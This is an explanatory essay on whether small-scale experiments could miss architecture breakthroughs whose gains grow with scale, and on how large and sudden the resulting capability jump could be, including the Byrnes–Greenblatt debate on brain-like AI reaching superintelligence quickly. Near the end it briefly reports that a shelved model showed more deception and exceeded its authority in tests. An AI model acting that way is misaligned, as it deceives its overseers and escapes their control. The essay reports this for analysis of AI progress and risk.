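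In these experiments, larger models needed less searching. A network may have many settings, but only a few combinations of them, an effective number g, affect the loss near its best value. If a laboratory tries M random combinations of settings, the expected gap between the best loss it finds and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1 / M^(2/g), as long as random noise is small. Trying 16 times as many combinations makes the gap four times smaller when g is 4, and 256 times smaller when g is 1. As models grew, g fell to 1. A laboratory can therefore do most of its tuning in small models, where each run takes less compute, and make only small adjustments later.

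Lourie and colleagues tried the method on the old dispute about where to put normalization layers. The original Transformer put them after each block, which made training delicate. In 2018 Baevski and Auli moved them before each block. An influential comparison in 2019 found the new position better in most settings, but the old one better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. The field took nearly three years to settle the question. It adopted the new position only in 2020, after Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that this position improves the signals that guide training at the start.

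The new experiment used models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. The team tried 128 combinations of settings at each size with normalization before the block. Normalization after the block is harder to tune, so the team tried 511, 512 and 128 combinations at the three sizes. The experiment used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model, and any large AI company could run it many times over.

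To understand how each design behaves as it grows, the team checked several things as well as comparing final losses. It tested whether the search had come close to the best settings, whether good settings became more common in larger models, whether models with equal loss had similar benchmark scores, and whether each design followed a scaling law. As models grew, good settings became much more common with normalization before the block but only slightly more common with normalization after it, where many runs still ended at a worse loss. Models with equal loss had similar abilities whichever design they used. Normalization before the block also scaled better over the sizes tested.

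Beyond those sizes, the result depended on an assumption about E, the floor of each scaling law. Normalization after the block appeared to win eventually if the team let the two designs have different floors, but normalization before the block stayed ahead if they shared one. Both versions predicted the largest models in the experiment about equally well, so the team could not tell from the data which assumption was right. The team preferred normalization before the block because it was easier to tune and did better where the measurements were most reliable. But the team knew the answer in advance, and a researcher with the same data in 2018 could reasonably have defended the other choice.

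Even if the floor is known exactly, extrapolation magnifies errors. Lourie and colleagues derive a formula for the simple case of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of size and loss. With four model sizes, each double the last, from 4 to 34 million parameters, a 1% error in the measured loss above the floor at the largest size becomes an error of about 2.2% at a billion parameters and 5.2% at a trillion. If γ is 0.15, the 5.2% error is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about 1.4. That is enough to hide most ordinary improvements, but not a constant tenfold gain. An unknown floor adds further error, which can be much larger.

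A well-funded laboratory can use the smallest models to tune both designs fairly and reject the obvious failures, then pay for a run at a billion parameters and another at ten billion. Each larger run replaces part of the extrapolation from small models with a measurement.

### How often small models choose correctly

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured decision accuracy, which is how often the scores of small and large models rank two options in the same order. Models were trained on each of 25 sets of training text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. The better dataset in each pair was the one that gave billion-parameter models the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The scores of 150-million-parameter models, which use about 2% of the compute, identified the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with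 50% for guessing. Eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

The 80% accuracy is an average over easy choices and near ties, so a small test can be very reliable when one option stands out. Suppose the scores at both sizes follow bell curves, with a correlation that produces 80% accuracy overall. If two options are half a standard deviation apart in the small test, the higher scorer also does better at the larger size about 69% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, this rises to about 97%. These two percentages are calculated from the assumed curves, not measured in the experiment.

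Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found direct support for this using the same 25 datasets. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the variation in a model's score near the end of training, each divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy across benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so alone. Some benchmarks had little noise but barely separated the models, while others separated them widely but were too noisy.

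The choice of measurement can therefore matter as much as the amount of compute. Small models almost never write correct programs, so tests that count correct programs cannot tell the models apart. When Magnusson and colleagues measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct program, decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose from about chance to 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, so a laboratory that saw no gain in mathematics at small scale would have learned very little from that result.

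Both of these studies rank datasets, not architectures, and their largest comparison is at a billion parameters. New architectures may be harder to rank because they can fail in ways that new data rarely causes, as when HybridNorm stopped training properly at 3 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues give a reason why architectures may be easier to rank. Equal loss means similar abilities when two designs train on the same data, though not necessarily when the data differs, so a laboratory testing architectures can compare losses and ignore noisy benchmarks. The best evidence on architectures still comes from Zhao and colleagues. In their tests, all seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline again, although their order changed.

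Magnusson and colleagues also looked for crossovers, where one option overtakes another as models grow. A ranking at a single size cannot predict crossovers, so its 80% accuracy suggests they are fairly uncommon. However, the curves in the experiment crossed often, and the team struggled to tell real crossovers from noise.

### Why laboratories still need large runs

A laboratory that relies on a ladder may also go wrong without any single test being badly wrong. Researchers accept a change because it helps at the scales they can afford to test, make it part of the baseline, and look for the next one. In the same 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Trenton Bricken, an AI researcher, compared the whole field to greedy evolution, in which whatever helps now survives. Douglas warned that a laboratory that keeps making small models more efficient may move away from the designs that lead to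 good large ones. He gave this as one reason to make large runs constantly as well, since they yield information that a laboratory cannot get any other way.

The losses can build up from changes that each look harmless. For example, ten changes might each bring a 1.1-fold gain at small scale and lose 2% of their multiplier with every tenfold increase in compute. Together they would bring a 2.6-fold gain in the small test. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the gain would fall to 1.4-fold, and after a hundred-thousandfold increase, the new recipe would be slightly worse than the old one. No ordinary test would detect these losses early, because a 2% loss is less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the earlier calculation.

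This is a serious objection to trusting a ladder in general, but it is much weaker against a single large gain. A tenfold gain that lost 2% with every tenfold increase in compute would still be 8.9-fold after a millionfold increase. It would have to shrink much faster to disappear over that range, and a laboratory would notice. If the gain halved at each step of the ladder, tests would measure 10, then 5, then 2.5, and each drop would be three standard deviations. The laboratory would be surprised only if the gain suddenly collapsed between the last test and the frontier run, and a last test at a tenth of frontier compute leaves only a tenfold range in which that could happen.

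Large runs are a slow and expensive way to test a new architecture. A laboratory can make only a few, and Shazeer said that at the largest scale researchers usually have a single run to learn from. If the results are disappointing, they have to work out which of many changes was responsible. A laboratory might therefore put a new architecture into a frontier run with few other changes, which would make the result easier to interpret but delay other improvements.

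A large run can reveal that an accepted design has stopped helping, but it gives no information about designs that the laboratory rejected in small models.

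## The case that a breakthrough could be missed and then adopted abruptly

A laboratory has little reason to return to a design that looked slightly worse than the Transformer in a small model. If the design's advantage grows with scale, or appears only above a certain scale, a laboratory using a scaling ladder discards it at the first step. Its value then stays hidden until someone tries it in a larger model for another reason, or until ordinary tests become large enough to show it. By then, laboratories may already own all the machines they need to use it at full size.

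### Constant, growing and threshold gains

How easily a laboratory could miss a breakthrough depends on how the efficiency multiplier, m, changes with compute. The table below compares three invented designs, each with a gain of about eightfold in a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 operations. One has a constant gain. Another has a growing gain that follows the formula

m(C) = 0.8 × (C / C0)^0.15

where C0 is 10^20 operations. The last has a threshold gain, which is absent below 10^24 operations.

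| Training compute (operations) | Constant gain | Growing gain | Threshold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 8 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10^24 | 8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 8 | 8.1 | 8 |

The smallest test is enough to detect the constant gain. In the same test, the design with the growing gain looks 20% worse than the old design, so a laboratory that continues only with designs that beat the old one rejects it. A second test with ten times the compute would show a 13% improvement. Neither result is impressive alone, but a straight line through the two points on logarithmic axes predicts the eightfold gain.

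One pair of tests would not be convincing. If each measurement has the random error assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of m), the measured slope is about one standard deviation above zero. Raising that to three standard deviations takes eight repeats at each size. Even then, the predicted gain in a frontier run would be uncertain by a factor of two, so it could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17. This range also assumes that the line stays straight for another five or six powers of ten.

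For a single design, all those repeats take less than 0.01% of the compute of a frontier run. For 100,000 designs, they take nearly as much compute as two frontier runs, even if the designs share the baseline runs, whereas testing each design once at 10^20 operations takes 2% of the compute of one frontier run. A laboratory can therefore measure slopes for the designs it has some reason to favor, but not for every design its researchers think of.

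As compute grows, tests would eventually reveal the design's growing gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. If a laboratory's smallest tests grew at that rate, the design would match the old one after about a year. It would take more than four years to show a twofold gain, which is roughly the smallest gain that would be believable from a single test. Somebody would also have to retest the design after it had failed.

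The threshold gain is harder to find. Below the threshold the design brings no improvement, so more repeats, better tuning and measurements of slope would not reveal one. A test at 10^24 operations would reveal the gain and use only 0.2% of the compute of a frontier run, so a laboratory could run a few hundred such tests. But its small tests would give it no reason to pick this design over thousands of others, so it would need some independent reason to expect a gain, such as a theory of what limits large models.

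### How much past progress depended on scale

The most direct evidence that important gains grow with compute comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. The paper tried to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements the team did not test, such as better data, might contribute up to another tenfold.

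The team suspected that the missing gains appear only at larger scale, so it measured how three designs improve with compute: a modern Transformer, an old-style Transformer without four later improvements, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM, the usual design for language before the Transformer, reads a text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

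The modern Transformer's loss fell with an exponent of 0.093, the old-style Transformer's with 0.089 and the LSTM's with 0.067. The two Transformers therefore stayed close, with the modern one about 1.3 times as efficient. The LSTM fell further and further behind, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

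The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for a typical training budget in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to an early Transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain, a better division of compute between parameters and data for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. The first two gains, which depend on compute, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

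The better division of compute between model size and data is the closer match to a missed breakthrough, although it is a training recipe and not an architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, showing that the two should grow in equal proportion. Later research traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the 2020 experiments. Using a formula derived by Gundlach's team, the gain from the correction is a factor of 1.01 at 10^19 operations, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.4 at 10^22. Even a very careful comparison at 10^19 operations would therefore have found a negligible gain.

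In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the delay occurred because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. He adds that researchers corrected it fairly soon after it began to matter. If he is right, the episode is evidence that small tests miss some gains, but not that those gains stay hidden long after they become valuable.

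The LSTM is weaker evidence for a missed breakthrough than the headline figure suggests. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already large in some of the smallest models the team trained. If the fitted curves hold for even smaller models, the LSTM would be ahead only below about 10^13 operations, far less than any laboratory would use for a serious test. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs do worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones, but they present this as an implication of their results, and none of the designs they scaled up behaved that way.

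The size of the extrapolated gain is also very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho, who led the earlier estimate, points out that the paper behind the new estimate extrapolates from LSTM runs of less than 10^17 operations to models several powers of ten larger. Whether a gain depends on scale could be different at those larger sizes. Better training data might also explain much of the progress, particularly in the past year, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Ho still thinks scale-dependent gains played an important role, but he does not regard the case as proven.

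When Gundlach's team kept the performance measured at 10^16 operations fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, its estimate of the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The team also found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

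Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that the paper by Gundlach and colleagues may understate the role of scale rather than exaggerate it. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and another of a twentyfold gain at 10^20. These estimates conflict badly, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but both suggest that the gain grows with compute.

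Henry Josephson's team reports a similar pattern in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Their review of past research and some small tests found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This is consistent with the worry that a laboratory could overlook such advances in small models, but the same pattern would appear if the people with the most compute made the most discoveries.

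Forethought gives a good reason to doubt that an advantage that grows with compute could stay hidden indefinitely. Eventually it becomes so large that even a clumsy implementation shows it. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, a badly built one would still easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Researchers would therefore need less skill or luck to recognize the design, as long as somebody built it.

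### Designs that remove a bottleneck

Gundlach's curves show gains growing, but not why. The AI researcher Beren Millidge offers an explanation in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (August 2026). He thinks the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop a model from improving as it grows, rather than to slightly reduce loss at a fixed size. He argues that loss falls smoothly with scale only if the data keep offering harder and rarer patterns to learn and the training procedure works. The architecture must also be able to represent those patterns, remain numerically stable and pass a useful training signal to most of its parameters.

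LSTMs had two such limits. Their fixed-size memory could not hold everything in a long text, and the training signal faded as it passed back through many tokens. Attention removed both limits by letting each token use all earlier ones directly. Long texts and large models make the limits worse, which would explain why the Transformer's lead grew with compute.

QK norm is a clearer example of a change whose benefit small tests understate. According to Millidge, it has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones. Attention compares a vector for one token, its query, with a vector for each earlier token, its key. Closer matches get higher scores, and an exponential function turns the scores into weights. To focus sharply on a few tokens, a model tends to learn ever longer vectors. The scores can then grow so large that the exponential exceeds what low-precision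 arithmetic can handle, which makes training unstable. Larger models are more vulnerable because each score is a sum over more numbers. QK norm prevents this instability by rescaling queries and keys before they are compared.

A laboratory that judged QK norm only by its loss in small models would probably reject it. But when a large run becomes unstable, engineers have an obvious reason to look for the cause, and they can record the attention scores and watch them grow. Instability is expensive and hard to overlook, so laboratories are unlikely to spend years without a fix.

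A bottleneck that only wastes compute could last much longer. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The outputs of different layers usually point in somewhat similar directions, so the total grows with depth and each later layer changes it less. Training still works, but extra layers help less than they could. A laboratory whose models have all had this weakness would see a smooth scaling curve and might take it for the best that any design could do. It would notice the waste only when somebody trained a large model without the weakness.

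Millidge suspects that most bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and compound with scale, and that few are hard limits. His intuition is that removing one often lowers loss slightly even in a small model. If so, most gains that seem to appear only above a certain scale actually grow with scale, and a laboratory could find them by testing models of several sizes. This would be harder if a model had several bottlenecks at once, because removing one may achieve little while another remains, as in the earlier example of small initial parameter values.

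Some methods may instead have a threshold because a model must already be fairly good to benefit from them. People make this argument in online debates about AI progress, and Epoch AI gives two examples: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, and training a model to reason at length before it answers. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but they became very important for much larger models.

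In a common version of reasoning training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the model will solve about 81% of the problems at least once. If the chance is one in a million, it will solve about 0.002%, and the training will achieve almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but Forethought reports that several studies found this kind of training much less effective in small models.

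Forethought also thinks that training models to reason probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the past few years. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from roughly ten times more pretraining compute. This is probably the best recent precedent for a large gain that small models could not have revealed. The precedent is imperfect because developers add reasoning training to a finished model rather than building a new architecture. Nobody has measured how the benefit of this training changes with compute as cleanly as Gundlach's team did for pretraining, and Forethought calls the evidence suggestive. But an architecture that mainly helped models to reason would be easy to miss in small-scale tests, because small models would reason too poorly to show the improvement.

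### A new kind of AI that is almost finished when people notice it

The most extreme scenario for an abrupt change involves a different kind of learning algorithm rather than a hidden gain in large models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He expects it to come from an algorithm closer to the one in the human brain. Once a version of that algorithm does anything impressive enough to look like a path to general intelligence, he thinks superintelligence will need only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, crossing the same gap with language models takes millions of person-years.

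Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs more or less one uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a fairly small genome to encode. This algorithm let people invent farming, science and rockets, although it didn't evolve for any of them. He concludes that an algorithm this powerful must exist, even though researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without finding it. He also believes it needs very little compute. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a system as capable as a person, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022.

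These beliefs would lead to an abrupt change only if the new algorithm became useful quickly, which Byrnes expects because it will not learn mainly by imitation. Language models acquire many human abilities quickly by imitating human text, but he expects this to limit how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that most of the work is in making such a system good at all, and that anything that would keep it below superintelligence would also have stopped it earlier. He therefore allows zero to two years for the approach to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, possibly within a single training run.

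This also explains why people might neglect the approach. Byrnes expects it to struggle to attract money and attention until it can do things that language models cannot, by which point little will be left to discover. He admits that very profitable technologies rarely get sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

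Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied with Christiano's argument that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first, perhaps mixed with language models. He also expects the algorithm to work first at enormous scale. Somebody would use a much less efficient version on a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Anyone watching the leading laboratories would see the change coming.

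Greenblatt thinks a simple idea can still take a long time to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, but they took many years of research. He also thinks a brain-like algorithm could make more use of imitation than the brain does. If developers trained an early version on a huge amount of human text, it would become useful sooner, and its later progress would look less sudden.

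Byrnes answered that imitation might interfere with understanding. A thoughtful person who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas a system that automatically learned to repeat the remark would gain an ability without the understanding. He expects a mixture that relies on imitation to do no better than a language model, and probably worse. That result would not affect his claim, because the 0 to 30 person-years begin only when the new system does impressive things that language models can't.

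The two also read the history of game-playing programs differently. Greenblatt pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and that some of them did quite well by imitating people. He estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes replied that language models are like the older Go programs, and the algorithm he expects is like the newer ones. Greenblatt observed that this comparison doesn't support a "brain in a basement", because it implies that language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and that the new approach would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute.

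Other participants argued about whether each part of a brain-like AI would have to be useful before the rest was built. Evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the human design was presumably useful when it appeared, and engineers might benefit from each part too. But engineers don't have to copy the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get no movement until the last piece is in place, even though cruder engines worked before it.

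The main dispute is whether anything would slow the last stage. Byrnes says that people who expect gradual progress have to name an obstacle that would let the system become impressive but still hold it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt names compute efficiency. He says the first system to match top human experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap could take years of research. Byrnes expects that once researchers understand the main idea, they will quickly find the missing details in thousands of existing neuroscience papers.

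Byrnes later used the history of language models to support his side. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm brought less than a tenfold gain from 2018 to early 2026. He infers that researchers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency for a given approach, so a long series of improvements would not slow down a new algorithm. He calls this weak evidence, and it depends on his estimate. It also comes from a single approach that attracted enormous investment, and an obscure rival with few researchers might take much longer to reach its limit.

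Noisy small-scale testing plays only a limited part in Byrnes's scenario. If a graphics card is enough to train the finished system, even the smallest test would reveal its value at once. The system stays hidden because nobody has finished it. A laboratory that tested an incomplete version against language models would see a poor result and reject it. Better statistics would not help, because the result would be accurate. A small group that believed in the theory could carry on at very little expense.

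### How large a jump could stay hidden

Greenblatt also put the chance of an extreme version of the basement scenario at roughly 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. This happens before any larger group has built powerful AI, and while other groups are not deliberately holding back.

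He considers a less extreme jump more likely. This would be a sudden paradigm shift, or a sudden large piece of algorithmic progress, that raises capabilities by at least as much as two years of overall AI progress. He equates that with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. He gives about a 10% chance of this happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% of it happening at some point before extremely powerful superintelligence. He warned that his 3% figure was not very stable, and he presented the others as rough impressions too. Although he expects mostly gradual progress, he thinks a very large jump is a serious possibility that people in AI safety somewhat underrate.

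The growing gain in the earlier table, at eightfold, would fall far short of this definition. If progress multiplies effective compute 400-fold in two years, an eightfold gain equals about eight months of progress.

A steeper curve could produce a jump of roughly the right size. The exponents that Gundlach's team measured imply that the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39. If a new design improved on the Transformer at that rate and started 20% behind at 10^20 operations, its gain would reach about 320-fold at 5 × 10^26. But a slope that steep is much easier to detect. At 10^21 operations, the design would already look about twice as good as the Transformer. With the same random error as before, the slope measured from a single pair of small tests would be almost three standard deviations above zero.

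A laboratory that tested every design only once, at the smallest size, could miss a breakthrough architecture. Comparing two sizes would probably reveal it, unless the gain appeared only above a certain size or the design was not yet finished.

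## Whether a delay makes the eventual jump smaller or larger

Suppose laboratories miss a better architecture and adopt it two years late. By then they have improved the old design and bought many more machines, so the jump from switching may be smaller or larger than it would have been without the delay. The reassuring view depends on a smaller jump, which happens only under particular conditions.

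### How many years of progress a gain is worth

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a design with multiplier m brings as much progress at once as the trend would bring in

years = log m / log g

Greenblatt's definition of a large jump equates a 400-fold increase with two years of progress, which implies that g is 20. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth 0.77 years, or about nine months. A laboratory that releases a model every three months would normally raise effective compute about 2.1-fold each time. If one of those releases also used the new architecture, the increase would be 21-fold, which is about a year's progress in three months.

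The value of g depends on growth in training compute and on software progress, which includes better data as well as better designs. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends assuming that compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table multiplies the two rates and converts the results.

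| Compute growth per year | Software gain per year | g | Years for a tenfold gain | Years for a 400-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Although g varies 25-fold in the table, the number of years varies only about 2.4-fold, so the uncertainty in g matters less than it might seem. Greenblatt uses a slightly lower figure, 15-fold a year, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* finds a much higher average software gain, about 58-fold a year, though its median is only 16-fold. But it measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, which may be faster than progress at the frontier.

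Growth in compute may also slow. From data through mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Laboratories could make training runs grow faster than that for only another year or two, by devoting a larger share of their machines to training. If training compute grew 2.2-fold and software tenfold, g would be 22, close to Greenblatt's figure. With slower growth, the trend would take longer to deliver the same gain as a given breakthrough, so the breakthrough would be worth more years of progress.

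The trend already includes past breakthroughs. If a few of them produced much of the measured progress, progress between breakthroughs is slower than g, and the next breakthrough is worth more years of ordinary progress than the table shows. The conversion also assumes that the old design could match the new one with enough compute. If the new design can do things the old one can't do at any size, m has no finite value.

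Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI system's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured against the range of ability among people in a given profession, and also lets its developer run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. He bases the ability estimate partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which differed by about one standard deviation. A 400-fold gain would then add about three standard deviations, roughly his estimate of the gap between the median employee of an AI company and its best few researchers. These figures are very uncertain. When he used the relation between human brain size and IQ instead, he got two to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

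### How the jump changes while laboratories wait

If a new design gives a constant tenfold gain, a two-year delay leaves the jump at tenfold. Progress with the old design continues in the meantime, so the jump starts from a higher level of ability. Governments and safety researchers get two more years to prepare, which could be very valuable, but only if their preparations would also help with an unfamiliar design.

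If the gain grows with compute, a delay makes the jump larger. The next table uses the growing-gain design from the previous section, whose multiplier rises as C^0.15. It assumes that frontier compute grows fivefold a year and that g is 20.

| Delay in years | Frontier compute (operations) | Multiplier | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 8.1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10 | 0.78 |
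| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 13 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 27 | 1.10 |

Each year of delay increases the gain by about 27% (a factor of 5^0.15), which adds only about one month of ordinary progress to the jump. At this rate, the gain would take 16 years to reach 400-fold. If frontier compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, each year of delay would increase the gain by about 13%.

A gain that grows faster with compute would make waiting riskier. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew roughly as C^0.39, where C is compute. At that rate, a gain would nearly double with each year of fivefold compute growth. Even so, each year of delay would add less than three months of progress to the jump, so most of a very large delayed jump would come from the design itself unless the delay lasted many years.

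Improvements to the old design can close the gap if they don't also work in the new one. To cancel the gap's 27% yearly growth, they would have to make the old design 1.27 times as efficient each year. If software improves fourfold a year, only about a sixth of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, would need to be specific to the old design. If it improves tenfold a year, a tenth would be enough. So a delay could quite plausibly shrink the jump, even when the new design's advantage grows with scale.

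The effect on a constant gain could be substantial. If a third of a fourfold yearly improvement were specific to the old design, a tenfold gain would fall to fourfold after two years, and the jump would shrink from about nine months of progress to less than six. This is the best case for the reassuring view. But nobody seems to have measured what share of progress is specific to one architecture, and the share could be small if much of the progress comes from better data, as Epoch AI thinks likely. Laboratories would also start improving the new design once they adopted it and might recover the lost ground within months, so the smaller jump would be followed by unusually fast progress.

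### How staging spreads a gain and gives warning

A design with multiplier m matches today's best model when trained with 1/m of frontier compute. On a scaling ladder that rises tenfold at each step, a design with a constant tenfold gain matches that model one step below the frontier, and one with a constant thousandfold gain matches it three steps below. The table gives each model's effective compute as a multiple of that of today's best model.

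| Share of frontier compute | Threefold gain | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 0.3 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |

With a thousandfold gain, the laboratory trains models that are tenfold and a hundredfold ahead before it trains the largest one. If it uses each of them, staging spreads the gain over three runs. A tenfold gain, as in the earlier example, arrives entirely in the last run, and a threefold gain doesn't reach parity before then. Smaller steps would help. If compute roughly tripled at each step, the tenfold gain would be split between two runs.

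How gradual the gain looks depends on the time between runs. A thousandfold gain would arrive at the ordinary pace if a laboratory waited about nine months between tenfold steps, taking 2.3 years to get from parity to the full run. If it waited three months, progress would be three times as fast as usual, even without other improvements. A laboratory in a hurry could go much faster. If a frontier run takes 90 days on all its machines, a run with a tenth of the compute takes nine days and one with a hundredth takes less than a day. These runs could take longer, since small models can't always use a whole cluster efficiently, but testing at successively larger scales still doesn't guarantee a long warning.

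The warning also comes later if the gain grows with scale. The design with an eightfold gain at the frontier has a smaller gain in smaller models, so it matches today's best model at about 1/6 of frontier compute instead of 1/8. On a tenfold ladder, the last test before the frontier run would match an old-design model trained with only 57% of frontier compute, so the laboratory's first model at least as good as today's best would be several times better.

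The steeper design from the previous section reaches parity at 1/65 of frontier compute, so its whole gain of about 320-fold comes over the last 65-fold increase in compute. In a more extreme case, each doubling of compute with a new design might bring as much progress as a thousandfold increase brings now. A single tenfold step would then bring almost eight years of ordinary progress, and a laboratory that wanted to advance gradually would need much smaller steps.

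Researchers can use a parity model to help predict the size of a jump. Because its abilities are close to those of systems already in use, they can also study how the unfamiliar design behaves, and whether their monitoring and training methods still work on it, before they build anything more capable.

### What would make a laboratory skip steps

After a parity result, a laboratory has little doubt that the design works, and the 1/m rule favors a full run unless failure would be very costly. Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival with the same idea could finish first. A laboratory that is already ahead can wait more easily. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception than its predecessor and had exceeded its authority in tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi suggested that OpenAI's rival Anthropic hold back its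 own next large models until the end of the year, unless someone caught up. He thought Anthropic could do this because its best model was ahead.

A laboratory could be in the same comfortable position as long as its breakthrough stayed secret. It could then test the design at several sizes without provoking a race. Secrecy would also discourage it from releasing the intermediate models, because they might reveal to competitors that a large gain was available. If the secret leaked, or if the laboratory suspected that a rival had found the same design, it might no longer have time for careful staging.

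Existing machines make it easier to skip steps, because a laboratory can move computers from serving customers to training. Its first full run with the new design might therefore use more compute than its usual frontier runs. If it doubled the compute for a design with a tenfold gain, the jump would be 20-fold, or a year of progress when g is 20.

Smaller companies could take part too if the gain were large enough. Epoch AI estimates that customers can rent enough chips for a run of about 10^24 operations with almost no waiting, for up to tens of millions of dollars. A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 operations is 500 times larger. With a design that gave a constant 500-fold gain, a company could therefore match today's best model on rented chips, and might do so before a frontier laboratory that hesitated to use the design.

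All of this depends on how well the design runs on existing chips. Graphics processors can run many kinds of algorithm, so most new architectures would probably work on them after some software development. If a design needed different hardware, each step might take years of construction. Epoch AI puts the lead time at one to two years for a large data center and four to five for a new chip factory. Other laboratories would then have much longer to notice and respond, and there would be more time for improvements to the old design to close the gap.

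The cost of rebuilding software delays adoption and filters out small improvements, so the designs that do get adopted bring larger jumps. Engineers have spent years making the Transformer fast to train across thousands of chips and cheap to serve to millions of users. A very different architecture would need much of that work again, and a laboratory won't pay for it to get a 10% gain. Once the laboratory has rebuilt the software for a medium-sized run, it has already paid most of the cost and has less reason to stop at that size.

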